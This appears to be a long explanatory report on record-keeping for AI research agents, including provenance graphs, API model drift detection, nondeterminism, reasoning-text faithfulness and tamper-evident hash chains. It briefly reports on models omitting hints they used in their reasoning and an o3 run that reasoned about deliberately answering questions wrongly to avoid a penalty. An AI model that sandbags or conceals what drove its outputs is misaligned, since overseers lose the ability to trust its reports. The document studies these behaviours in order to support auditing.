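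Souza and colleagues apply their graph of linked records to metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of different settings for the next one, and a language model chooses between them. Each choice influences later ones, and a print can have thousands of layers. An engineer could trace a faulty layer back through the graph to the prompt and the sensor reading behind it. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished when they wrote, so their evaluation shows that the records connect, but not that anyone has used them to catch a real fault.

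Some models that steer research have no prompts to log. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) points to classifiers and numerical models, whose records should connect the input and the model's state to the decision rule, the resulting action and its consequences. If the hypothetical hospital used a program that gave each patient a score between 0 and 1, the cut-off would matter as much as the score, because raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 could exclude dozens of patients without any change to the model.

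*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) compares PROV's vocabulary with what AI agents do and finds that use, generation and derivation apply unchanged. Research also needs to record whether one item supports or contradicts another. PROV cannot express this directly, because it depends on the content of both items as well as how they were produced. A PROV record of the hypothetical patient would correctly show that the label "eligible" came from a letter, but not that the letter was too old to count.

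### Linking each claim to its evidence

Rasheed and colleagues propose to fill this gap with a graph of sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each supporting link has a strength between 0 and 1.

They also define a research agent as auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them (*E*<sub>verify</sub> ≪ *E*<sub>generate</sub>). The reviewers may use only the agent's outputs, the graph and the cited sources. An agent fails this test if reviewers have to rerun experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs.

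The test is appealing, but it is unclear whose effort counts as generation. If it is the agent's, almost any human check fails the test, since an agent can write a report in minutes. Rasheed and colleagues' example compares the evaluators' hours with the time needed to do the research by hand, which seems more useful. By that standard, checking a label in the hypothetical trial should take the nurse much less time than it would take her to screen the patient herself.

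Four measures make the idea more precise. To illustrate them, suppose the label "eligible" rests on two claims: the patient has symptoms of heart failure, and she has an acceptable kidney test from the past three months. The agent cites two clinic notes for the symptoms and the old letter for the kidney test. It also read another note that describes her breathing as normal, but did not mention it.

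| Measure | Calculation | Hypothetical patient |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to their sources ÷ all claims | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Provenance soundness | Cited sources that really support their claim ÷ all claim–source pairs | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system reported ÷ all such conflicts | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3 |

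A team would need to measure soundness to find the old letter and contradiction transparency to find the note that the agent left out, because the record looks perfect on coverage alone.

The measures are harder to calculate than they look in the table. To calculate the share of conflicts that the system reported, someone first has to find them all. For soundness, Rasheed and colleagues count a source as supporting a claim if a score passes a threshold that depends on the field, so the result varies with the scoring method and the threshold. They illustrate the arithmetic with four sources and three claims about AI search, where coverage rises from 0.33 to 1 once the links are explicit, but this example is not a test on real reviewers.

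Some practitioners reply that time-stamped logs are enough and that graphs take too much work to maintain. Rasheed and colleagues answer that checking by hand can easily take more work than producing the research, while a program can check a link in a graph within milliseconds. That is a good argument for graphs where many people will rely on the result, but it does not settle who should draw the links. An agent that draws its own links could write a sentence first and attach a plausible source afterwards.

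Kim and colleagues' system, LEDGER, partly avoids this problem. It copies the agent's transcript unchanged, and a separate tracing agent then groups the entries and links claims to files and checks. Kim and colleagues treat the copied entries as evidence and the links as interpretation, so a reviewer who doubts a link can open the original entry. The system also lists any part of the transcript it could not recognise. Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on one data analysis session and one coding session, but did not measure whether reviewers worked faster or made fewer mistakes.

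### Files, results and claims as the units of record

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, August 2026) proposes organizing the whole log around what the agent produces. In this design, every dataset, draft, plan, figure and claim has its own identifier and history. The entry for an event that turns one item into another lists both items. The log links each test score to the exact item tested and the version of the test. For each claim, it records the document the claim relies on, the place in that document, the value found there and how that value bears on the claim.

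In one example, a draft reports a score of 87.4 while the results file contains 84.7. A checking program compares the two and attaches a "failed" verdict to the claim. A reviewer can then list every failed claim without reading the transcript. If better evidence later overturns a claim that passed, the log keeps both the old verdict and the new one.

The proposal also calls for recording what the agent or its users discarded. A reader who sees only the surviving experiments cannot detect the selection by test score that Luo and colleagues observed. People can also make the mistake of selecting by test score. Suppose the hypothetical hospital tried six versions of its instructions on the same 100 patients, and the best one labelled 96 correctly. Part of that result is probably luck, and a reviewer needs the other five results to judge how much. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni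 and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 67% disclosed something about their attempts and how they selected among them. This figure is rough because a second coder agreed with only 60% of these judgements in a small sample.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) also argues for keeping dead ends, and proposes a research package in which each claim has a status, pointers to its evidence and a statement of what would disprove it. One sample claim is that a language model can convert papers into the new format without losing information. An accuracy drop of more than 5% on questions about the papers would disprove it, and the entry points to a test with 450 questions. Such a condition is most convincing if a timestamp shows that it predates the result. The format also labels human input, model proposals and executed work separately, which helps readers tell experiments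 that ran from those the model only suggested. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) observes that these entries lack a check that a computer can run, and adds one.

The log should also record how people direct the system. Yin and colleagues would log each pause, approval or correction, along with who issued it and which step put it into effect. They warn that a later automatic step can overwrite a person's correction. In the hypothetical trial, the team might reword the instructions after 900 patients to forbid using kidney values from letters, and a software update at patient 1,200 might then restore the old wording. If the log linked the correction to the runs that used it, anyone could see where it stopped applying.

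Yin and colleagues have not tested their design on reviewers either, and they consider the right level of detail the hardest open question. A team that gave every scratch file an identifier would have more identifiers than it could manage. For the trial, it seems reasonable to give an identifier to each label, each document cited for it and each version of the instructions, and to leave individual sentences of reasoning in the transcript without their own identifiers.

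### One complete entry

The following hypothetical entry records the agent labelling a patient. It uses Ojewale and colleagues' core fields and fills the "details" field with the kind of evidence links that Yin and colleagues propose.

| Field | Content | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | P0412-07 | Which event does a complaint or correction concern? |
| Time | 17 March 2026, 10:42:08 UTC | Did the label come before or after a change in the instructions? |
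| System | Screening scaffold, version 1.3 | Which software ran the tool calls and wrote this entry? |
| Actor | Account "screening-agent", on behalf of the research team | Did a person or the agent choose the label, and who answers for it? |
| Event type | Label issued | How many labels did the agent issue that day? |
| Model | Vendor's model name and version | Did errors become more common after a change of model? |
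| Dataset | Patient list of 16 March, patient P0412 | Whom does the label concern? |
| Deployment | Instructions version 1, approval A-03 | Had anyone approved these instructions? |
| Details: claim | "Eligible", with the model's one-sentence reason | What reason did the agent give at the time? |
| Details: symptoms | Clinic notes 3 and 8, which mention breathlessness | Does the patient's chart support the first criterion? |
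| Details: kidney test | Letter of 14 July 2025, value 58, age 246 days | Did the agent keep to the three-month limit? |
| Details: failed steps | Laboratory search timed out at event P0412-04, no retry | Did the agent try to find a recent test? |
| Details: transcript | Storage location and fingerprint | Where can an investigator read the whole run? |
| Hashes and signature | Two fingerprints and the scaffold's signature | Has anyone changed or removed an entry? |

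The scaffold writes most of this entry, but the label, the reason and the choice of documents come from the model. The scaffold can confirm that a tool call in this run returned the letter and that the letter contains the value 58, but not that the letter led the model to its conclusion. The entry should therefore mark which parts the model supplied.

The scaffold should also calculate the age of the test from the date on the letter instead of relying on the model. A simple program could then compare 246 days with the three-month limit and warn the nurse before she agreed.

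The log records her agreement as a separate event under her own account, with the time she opened the case and what her screen displayed. If someone later corrects the label, the correction gets a new entry that points to this one.

If an agent keeps notes between runs, the log should also show when the agent wrote or changed a note, and which later runs used it. Ding and colleagues point out that when a system summarises or merges its stored notes, a cautious finding can lose its qualification without anyone noticing. For example, a screening agent might note after patient 40 that a letter was acceptable "because the laboratory was offline", shorten this to "letters are acceptable", and apply it to hundreds of other patients.

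### How much detail to keep

Teams can choose between three broad levels of detail.

| Level | What it adds | What speaks for it | What it leaves open in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Times, versions, accounts, labels and fingerprints of texts | Little private information, and easy to search | Whether the agent used an outdated test |
| Full text | Instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results | Outsiders can compare the label with what the agent read | Whether the laboratory had a recent result that the agent never received |
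| Full text and snapshot | Software, settings and a frozen copy of the data | Someone can repeat the run under nearly the same conditions | Why the model responded as it did |

Metadata may be enough for a busy service whose outputs have small consequences, or as an index to fuller records. In most research, storage space is a weak reason to record only metadata. If 2,000 transcripts took up 200 kilobytes each, they would fit into 400 megabytes. The private information in them is the more serious concern.

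Recording the full text seems the right minimum when an AI system affects a result or a person. In Luo and colleagues' tests, logs made it easier to detect selective reporting and poorly chosen benchmarks, and the code helped further in detecting faulty implementation. Ding and colleagues count a record as a trace only if it contains the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs needed to reconstruct the run, and the seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. Screenshots and selected transcripts do not qualify. By their count, 83% of the 24 research systems had released code, but only 38% had released seeds or traces.

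Snapshots matter most when the agent's surroundings change. Suppose the agent in the hypothetical laboratory screened the patient on 17 March, and a new kidney result reached the database the next day. An auditor who looked in June would find a recent test and might conclude that the agent had ignored it. A copy of the database frozen on 17 March would show that the result was not there yet. Ding and colleagues similarly consider a link to a code repository insufficient without the environment, scripts and data needed to rerun the result. But copying a whole hospital database would be expensive and very hard to justify to patients.

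A log can mix these levels. Yin and colleagues suggest recording lightweight identifiers for most items and fuller evidence for selected claims. The hypothetical hospital could keep the full text for every patient, one copy of each software version, and a daily copy of only the kidney results for the patients screened that day.

Some signs that a log holds too little appear early. Staff have to ask a particular colleague what happened, or run the model again to find out. The only source for a number in the draft paper is the model's prose. The log contains no failed calls or abandoned attempts, although every long project has some. Readers cannot tell whether a field is blank because someone removed private data or because nobody recorded it.

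For a more systematic check, Yin and colleagues propose writing the common audit questions as searches, such as one for all final claims without evidence, and testing whether the log contains enough to answer them. The hospital could do this with its first ten patients, before it screens the other 1,990. Someone outside the team would try to answer the questions from the record without help. Each question that they could not answer, or that took them an hour, would point to an event or field to add while the team could still capture it.

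## Recording a model that cannot be inspected

The hypothetical hospital cannot record everything by adding fields to its log, because some of the information is on the vendor's servers or inside the model. The entry for patient P0412 gives the model's name and version only as the vendor reported them. The entry also doesn't show whether the same model would label the same patient "eligible" a second time.

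### What a model name guarantees

Research teams usually reach a closed model through an API, which lets their software send text to the provider's servers and receive a reply. Each request names a model, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. Google distinguishes stable names, whose models "usually don't change", from names ending in "latest", which it switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. If a team used a "latest" name to screen patients in a three-month study, it might use two different models while its log showed the same name throughout.

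Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that every model ID refers to one fixed set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and that an updated model gets a new ID. Some older models also have a shorter alias that points to the newest dated version, so teams should request the full ID and log both the model name they requested and the one returned with each reply.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not, because the provider can still change the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and picks the words. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults of this kind from August and September 2025. One of them sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their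 later requests tended to go there too. A customer's log would have shown the correct model name throughout. Even Anthropic took weeks to find the faults, partly because its tests did not detect the decline in quality and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

Products built around a model can change too. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which touched the model. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Once a session had been idle for an hour, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from it. A new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and was linked to a 3% drop in performance in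 one test. Researchers who used Claude Code in those weeks need its version number and effort setting in their log, because the model name doesn't distinguish an analysis run on 3 March from one run on 5 March.

### Testing whether the model has changed

A team can check for changes itself by sending the same test prompts at regular intervals. The hypothetical hospital might submit 20 invented patient cases every morning and compare the labels. With so few answers, it could easily miss a small change, and larger tests cost more. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

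A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. To detect changes in a model, Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities from one day to the next. A change in the weights shifts these averages even if the visible text stays the same. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year.

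Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single company, and found 37 suspected changes. None were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download but which these companies were running for customers. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details of earlier suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the 37 changes may have been harmless.

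Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes without them, using prompts for which two different first words of the reply are almost equally likely. At the least random setting, an unchanged model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, while even a tiny change in the weights tends to make the model give the same word every time. If the two words are equally likely, three requests with a single prompt would produce identical replies from an unchanged model a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore send three requests for each of five prompts, which reduces the chance of this happening on all of them to 1 in 1,024.

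Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. The test failed on two other endpoints because the provider hid the reasoning text, which included the first word the model wrote.

### Testing whether it is the right model

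Both methods compare a model with its earlier self, so they reveal nothing if the wrong model was there from the first day. A team that holds a copy of the weights can test for this as well. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method that sends 200 prompts to the service and calculates how surprising each reply would be if the named model had written it. The score for one reply is

z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) ÷ √(Σσ<sub>t</sub>²)

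where s<sub>t</sub> is the surprise of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), H<sub>t</sub> is the average surprise the named model would produce at that point, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is the variance. Honest companies choose different settings, which shift all the replies together, so the method first adjusts for this common shift. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. A service that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model should have too many of them.

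When a cheaper model answered one request in ten, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 test settings. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest endpoints. But it never detected a 10% substitution in ordinary long replies when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run on its developer's own platform. A research team might well worry about such a swap. A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and use the right model only for those, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

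The hypothetical hospital cannot run this test because its vendor keeps the weights private. It can still run a daily change test and store the results beside the transcripts. If the change test showed a shift on 1 May, a statistician could compare the labels from before and after that date.

### After the model retires

Even a model that has been identified exactly will eventually become unavailable. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before shutting down its main models. It is due to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in GPT-5's version name. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. A hospital that had screened patients with that model in March would have had about eight months to rerun a case, but allegations of research misconduct can arrive years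 later.

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date. OpenAI may sell continued access to some customers. A team can't count on either arrangement for a trial, so after a retirement notice it should run any replays it may need, including those of disputed cases, before the model is retired.

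### Why the same input gives different outputs

A replay is only informative if the team knows how much outputs vary when nothing has changed. Most of the variation is deliberate. The model gives each possible next token i a score z<sub>i</sub>, and the software draws a token at random with probability

P(i) = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub>/T</sup>

T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the token with the highest score. At zero the software should take that token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

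In practice it does not, because computers round numbers. A machine that kept only three digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it would round away each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but still round, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Drawing on work by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why this order varies. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch changes how the chip groups its additions. The same batch gives the same result each time, but customers cannot choose their batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

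In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues searched for sensitive prompts by sending single-token prompts to 131 endpoints, sending each prompt three times at temperature zero. At 73% of the endpoints, at least one of the first 1,000 prompts produced different first words when repeated.

Users are also losing some controls. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its API. OpenAI describes an older method in which the user fixes a seed and checks a "system fingerprint" that identifies the current weights and server configuration. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that outputs can still differ when both match. The fingerprint is still worth logging where it exists, because a change in it means that something on the server or in the request has changed.

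Exact repetition is possible, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls it a tractable engineering problem. The paper describes software that performs the additions in the same order for every batch size but runs more slowly. Another system, LLM-42, enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it. Only the party that runs the server can install either one.

### How many repeats a replay needs

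A team that rents a model has to measure the variation by repeating the request. If an output occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The first three rows below use this formula with a 95% chance, and the other two use standard sample-size formulas.

| Aim of the replay | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| See an output that occurs in half of all runs | 5 |
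| See an output that occurs in one run in ten | 29 |
| See an output that occurs in one run in a hundred | 299 |
| Estimate how often a label occurs, to within 10 percentage points | About 100 |
| Tell a rate of 80% from a rate of 60% | About 80 of each version |

A single replay therefore reveals little about how often the agent gives a particular label. If the hypothetical agent labelled patient P0412 "not eligible" when the hospital reran it, the March label might be rare or might occur in half of all runs. At RECTIFIER's cost of 11 cents per patient, 29 repeats would cost about $3 for one patient and $6,400 for all 2,000. The hospital could afford to repeat the disputed cases and a random sample.

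Long runs are harder to repeat than single answers. If an agent makes the same choice at each step 95% of the time, it will repeat a 20-step run 36% of the time. Rasheed and colleagues warn that rerunning an agent's steps may produce different choices, so a rerun cannot make up for an incomplete log. It is better to repeat only the step in question, giving the model the exact text it had before that step, including the logged results of its tool calls. For P0412, the hospital would repeat the step just after the laboratory search timed out and count how often the agent turned to the old letter.

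### Whether reasoning text gives the real reason

The transcript of that step contains reasoning text in which the agent adopts the letter's kidney value. Several experiments have tested how far such text can be trusted, and most use the same design. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added to the prompt, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check the reasoning text for any mention of the hint.

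Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeats the test on several model families. One grader, a Claude Sonnet model, judged that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. A second, which combined keyword patterns with a locally run model, put the figure at 82.6% for the same outputs. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appealed to the user's own opinion. Because the two studies tested different sets of models and the result depends so much on the grader, the higher figures are weak evidence that reasoning text has become more faithful.

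*Lie to Me* also reports that models in every family acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. Models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning text than in their final answers. The one-sentence reason attached to the hypothetical label "eligible" is therefore probably a poorer guide than the reasoning text behind it, and a log that kept only the sentence would lose the better evidence.

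These experiments may make reasoning text look less informative than it is. A multiple-choice question needs little working, so a model can follow a hint without writing about it. In a 20-step task, the model carries much of what it has found from one step to the next as text, so leaving a factor out is harder. This seems plausible for facts such as dates and test results, but less so for an influence like a patient's sex, which could slightly bias each judgement without the model needing to mention it.

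Reasoning text is thus better evidence of what it contains than of what it omits. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly, because scoring too well would bring a penalty. Nobody could have learned this from the wrong answers alone. But if the text never mentions a patient's sex, an investigator can conclude very little about whether it affected the output, and would have to replay the case with the sex changed to find out.

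### What providers hold back

With most closed models, the hospital would not receive the reasoning text. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic now states that what users see is "never the raw chain of thought". Users can choose whether to receive the summary, and some models omit it by default. Customers receive the full reasoning only as an encrypted block, which their software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. Customers cannot switch off reasoning on Claude Fable 5.1.

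OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* likewise explains that the company shows reasoning only as summaries, for safety, though customers can request an encrypted version. Even the summaries are sometimes missing. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply to complaints describes this as known and expected for o3 under certain conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. Agents always use tools, so their transcripts would have been the most likely to have gaps.

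The blogger McCanna opened the session logs that Claude Code had saved on disk and found an encrypted string of 600 characters instead of the reasoning text. Anthropic holds the key, and according to McCanna, customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning.

A summary adds a second source of doubt because it may omit part of the reasoning. For example, it could leave out the sentence in which the hypothetical agent decides to use an eight-month-old test. The hospital can reduce this risk by having the agent submit each decision through a tool call with required fields, such as the document used for the kidney criterion and its date. The scaffold would log the full call regardless of what the provider withheld. This would record the decision but not any hidden considerations behind it.

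The hospital should store the encrypted blocks too, since a contract might oblige the vendor to decrypt them for an investigation. The model may also need them in a replay to continue from the same point. But on several of Anthropic's newest models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. An outside auditor with a separate account would have to repeat the step without the original reasoning, so it makes more sense to run the replay through the hospital's account while the auditor watches.

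System prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text, are easier to deal with. Teams that use an API write their own and can log them. Chat applications add one from the provider, which the user may never see. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* links to the prompt used in the company's own apps, but a published prompt is a reliable record only if the provider controls changes to the one in use. Chauvin and colleagues recount that the version of xAI's model Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a faulty update for the third. The API is therefore the safer choice for research that someone may later have to defend.

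Providers also delete their copies, usually long before anyone files a complaint. Under the standard API terms of 2025, OpenAI kept most inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and Google kept prompts sent to its Gemini API for 55 days to detect abuse. These periods vary by product and contract, and providers revise them, so the team should save a dated copy of the terms that applied to its runs. A longer period would not help much, because the provider controls its copy, and the 2025 faults at Anthropic showed that privacy rules can keep even a provider's own engineers from reading it.

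### Models that a team can archive

An open-weight model removes several of these obstacles. The team can download the weights, record their fingerprint, and store them with the software that ran them. A model with 31 billion weights takes up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary disk. No provider can then retire the model or change it unnoticed. The full reasoning text is also available. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can handle the unedited reasoning of the company's open-weight models. OpenAI's hosted models do not reveal theirs.

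These advantages depend on who runs the model. Most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected in 2025 affected open-weight models on rented servers. A team that rents such a model knows its name and can test it against a local copy, but can't control what the host serves.

Rerunning an archived model requires a record of the hardware and software it ran on, as well as its weights. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures how accuracy varies across 12 hardware and software configurations when the model always picks the most probable token, and notes that studies often overlook such factors. The archive should therefore state the type and number of chips, the numerical precision, the batch size and the software version.

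An auditor with the archived weights can also feed a logged transcript back through the model and calculate how probable each token was. This check involves no randomness because the model generates nothing new. *API-TAIL* scores replies this way, one at a time and with software that fixes the order of the calculations, and repeated audits of the same text give identical results to the last digit.

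To run the open model, the hospital must buy or rent suitable machines and employ someone to maintain them. The open model might also screen less accurately, and a better record would not make up for missing patients whom a better model would have found. The hospital could check this by running both models on the same few hundred patients whom the nurse has already checked. If the open model misses no more patients than the other, the case for using it is strong, particularly since the clinic notes would never leave the hospital.

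### What measurements inside the model can add

With an open model, a team can log what happens inside it as well as the text. The simplest measurement is the probability of each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) uses token probabilities to study variation that readers of the text would not notice. In the hypothetical trial, a label with a probability of 0.52 was nearly a coin toss, and the scaffold could send such cases to the nurse whatever the label. But a high probability does not mean the label is right, because once the reasoning text has concluded that the patient qualifies, "eligible" is almost certain to follow, even if the conclusion rests on an outdated test.

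Deeper measurements use activations, the numbers that the layers of the model pass to one another while it processes a text. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to detect whether the activations contain a given piece of information, such as the patient's sex. Storing all activations would be impractical. A model with 60 layers, each producing 5,000 two-byte numbers, generates 600 kilobytes per token, so 2,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens would fill 12 terabytes. Anyone with the weights and the exact input can calculate the activations again, apart from small rounding differences, so the log only has to preserve the input token by token.

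A successful probe shows that the model represented the patient's sex, as expected if the notes mention it, but not that sex influenced the label. To test that, researchers can alter the relevant activations, run the model again and see whether the label changes. This gives better evidence of a cause than reasoning text does, but only for the factor they chose to alter. Researchers cannot yet use such measurements to fully explain why a large model gave a particular patient a particular label.

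For the hypothetical hospital, the choice of arrangement would decide which questions it could still answer after the trial.

| Question | Provider's chat application | Closed model through an API, with a fixed ID and the team's own log | Open-weight model on a rented server | Open-weight model that the team archives and runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | The user's text, but perhaps not the system prompt | Everything the scaffold sent | Everything the scaffold sent | Everything |
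| Which model answered? | Only the name on the screen | The provider's statement, with test prompts to reveal later changes | A statistical test against a local copy, which can miss close relatives | The archived weights, identified by their fingerprint |
| How often would the same input give the same label? | No reliable answer, since the product may change | An estimate from repeats, until the model retires | An estimate from repeats, while the host keeps the model unchanged | An estimate at any later date, or an exact repeat with suitable software |
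| What reasoning text did the model write? | A summary at most | Usually a summary at most, with an encrypted copy | The full text, if the host returns it | The full text |
| How probable was the label? | No answer | An answer only if the provider returns log probabilities | An answer from a local copy, if the host served the named model | An exact answer for the logged text |
| Why did the model choose the label? | No answer | The effect of changing the input | The effect of changing the input | The effect of changing the input or the activations, but no full explanation |

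## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

Whichever arrangement the hypothetical hospital chooses, most of the evidence will come from its own log, and the hospital is one of the parties an investigator might suspect. Someone who wanted to hide the old kidney test would only have to change a number in a file. Cryptography offers a way to detect such a change with little effort. An event that never entered the log is harder to detect, because that takes a second record that somebody else kept.

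### A hash chain with three entries

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes how scientists used to guard against altered records with laboratory notebooks. The notebooks had numbered, sewn-in pages, and researchers dated their entries and left no page blank. Tampering with a page would probably leave marks. A computer file can be altered without leaving such marks, so Haber and Stornetta protected the content itself.

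A cryptographic hash function is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint quickly, but nobody can feasibly find two different texts that share one. SHA-256, a widely used function from NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), produces fingerprints of 256 bits, which programs usually print as 64 digits and letters. Changing a single digit in a long transcript produces a completely different fingerprint.

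In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues' library does this with SHA-256 and gives the first entry a fixed starting value. SHA-256 takes too long to calculate by hand, so the hypothetical chain below uses a toy rule. The software multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds 13 times the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 200.

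| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory search timed out after 30 seconds | 200 | 7 × 200 + 13 × 30 = 1,790 | 790 |
| 2 | Agent used a kidney test 246 days old | 790 | 7 × 790 + 13 × 246 = 8,728 | 728 |
| 3 | Agent issued label 1, "eligible" | 728 | 7 × 728 + 13 × 1 = 5,109 | 109 |

Suppose someone later changes 246 days to 46, which would satisfy the three-month rule. A checker recalculates entry 2 and gets 7 × 790 + 13 × 46 = 6,128, so the fingerprint should be 128. The entry still carries 728, so the check fails there. If the forger replaces 728 with 128, entry 2 passes, but the check fails at entry 3, which still gives 728 as the previous fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues' verifier reports the position of the first mismatch. The chain in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also numbers its entries, which lets a checker tell a missing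 entry from an altered one.

However, the forger can also recompute the later fingerprints. With 128 as the previous fingerprint, entry 3 comes to 7 × 128 + 13 × 1 = 909, and now every check passes. A computer could redo a million entries in about a minute. Whoever controls the whole chain can also cut entries off the end, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain (*BioFirewall*, 2026). In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but not at the last event, because no later fingerprint depended on it.

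### Giving the latest fingerprint to someone else

The forger cannot change a copy of the latest fingerprint that someone else already holds. If the ethics committee received the message "3 entries, 109" on the evening of 17 March, a three-entry chain that ends in 909 must have changed since then. The committee can use this number to detect a change to any earlier entry without learning anything about the patients. In *Halo-record*, Zorz (2026) calls the holder of the count and fingerprint a witness, and notes that a witness run by the operator gives the operator's customers no proof.

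An organization can also publish its log's fingerprint in a newspaper, as outside evidence of what the log contained. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber holding copies of the *New York Times* that contain the current fingerprint of the chain kept by Surety, a company that has used the method since 1995. To rewrite its chain unnoticed, Surety would have to replace every printed copy.

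The hospital could also pay a timestamping service. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) sets out a standard way for such a service to give evidence that data existed before a particular time. The hospital sends a fingerprint, and the service adds the date and time and digitally signs the result with a secret key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A dishonest service could still sign a false date, so Haber and Stornetta proposed including details of the previous customer's request in each certificate. To backdate a document, the service would then have to replace certificates that other customers already hold.

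The hospital gets weaker protection if it signs its own log. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a chain that needs a secret key to calculate each fingerprint. The check detected all 500 tampering attempts because the simulated attacker did not have the key. Such a chain is useful against an intruder who reaches the files, but the hospital has the key and could recalculate every fingerprint. Signatures are more useful for showing which system wrote an entry, for example whether a kidney result came from the laboratory database or the scaffold.

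A public blockchain, a ledger kept by many independent computers, removes the need to agree on a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that posting one fingerprint for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They consider this justified when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance whom to trust. The parties to a clinical trial can agree in advance, so the ethics committee or a timestamping service should be enough.

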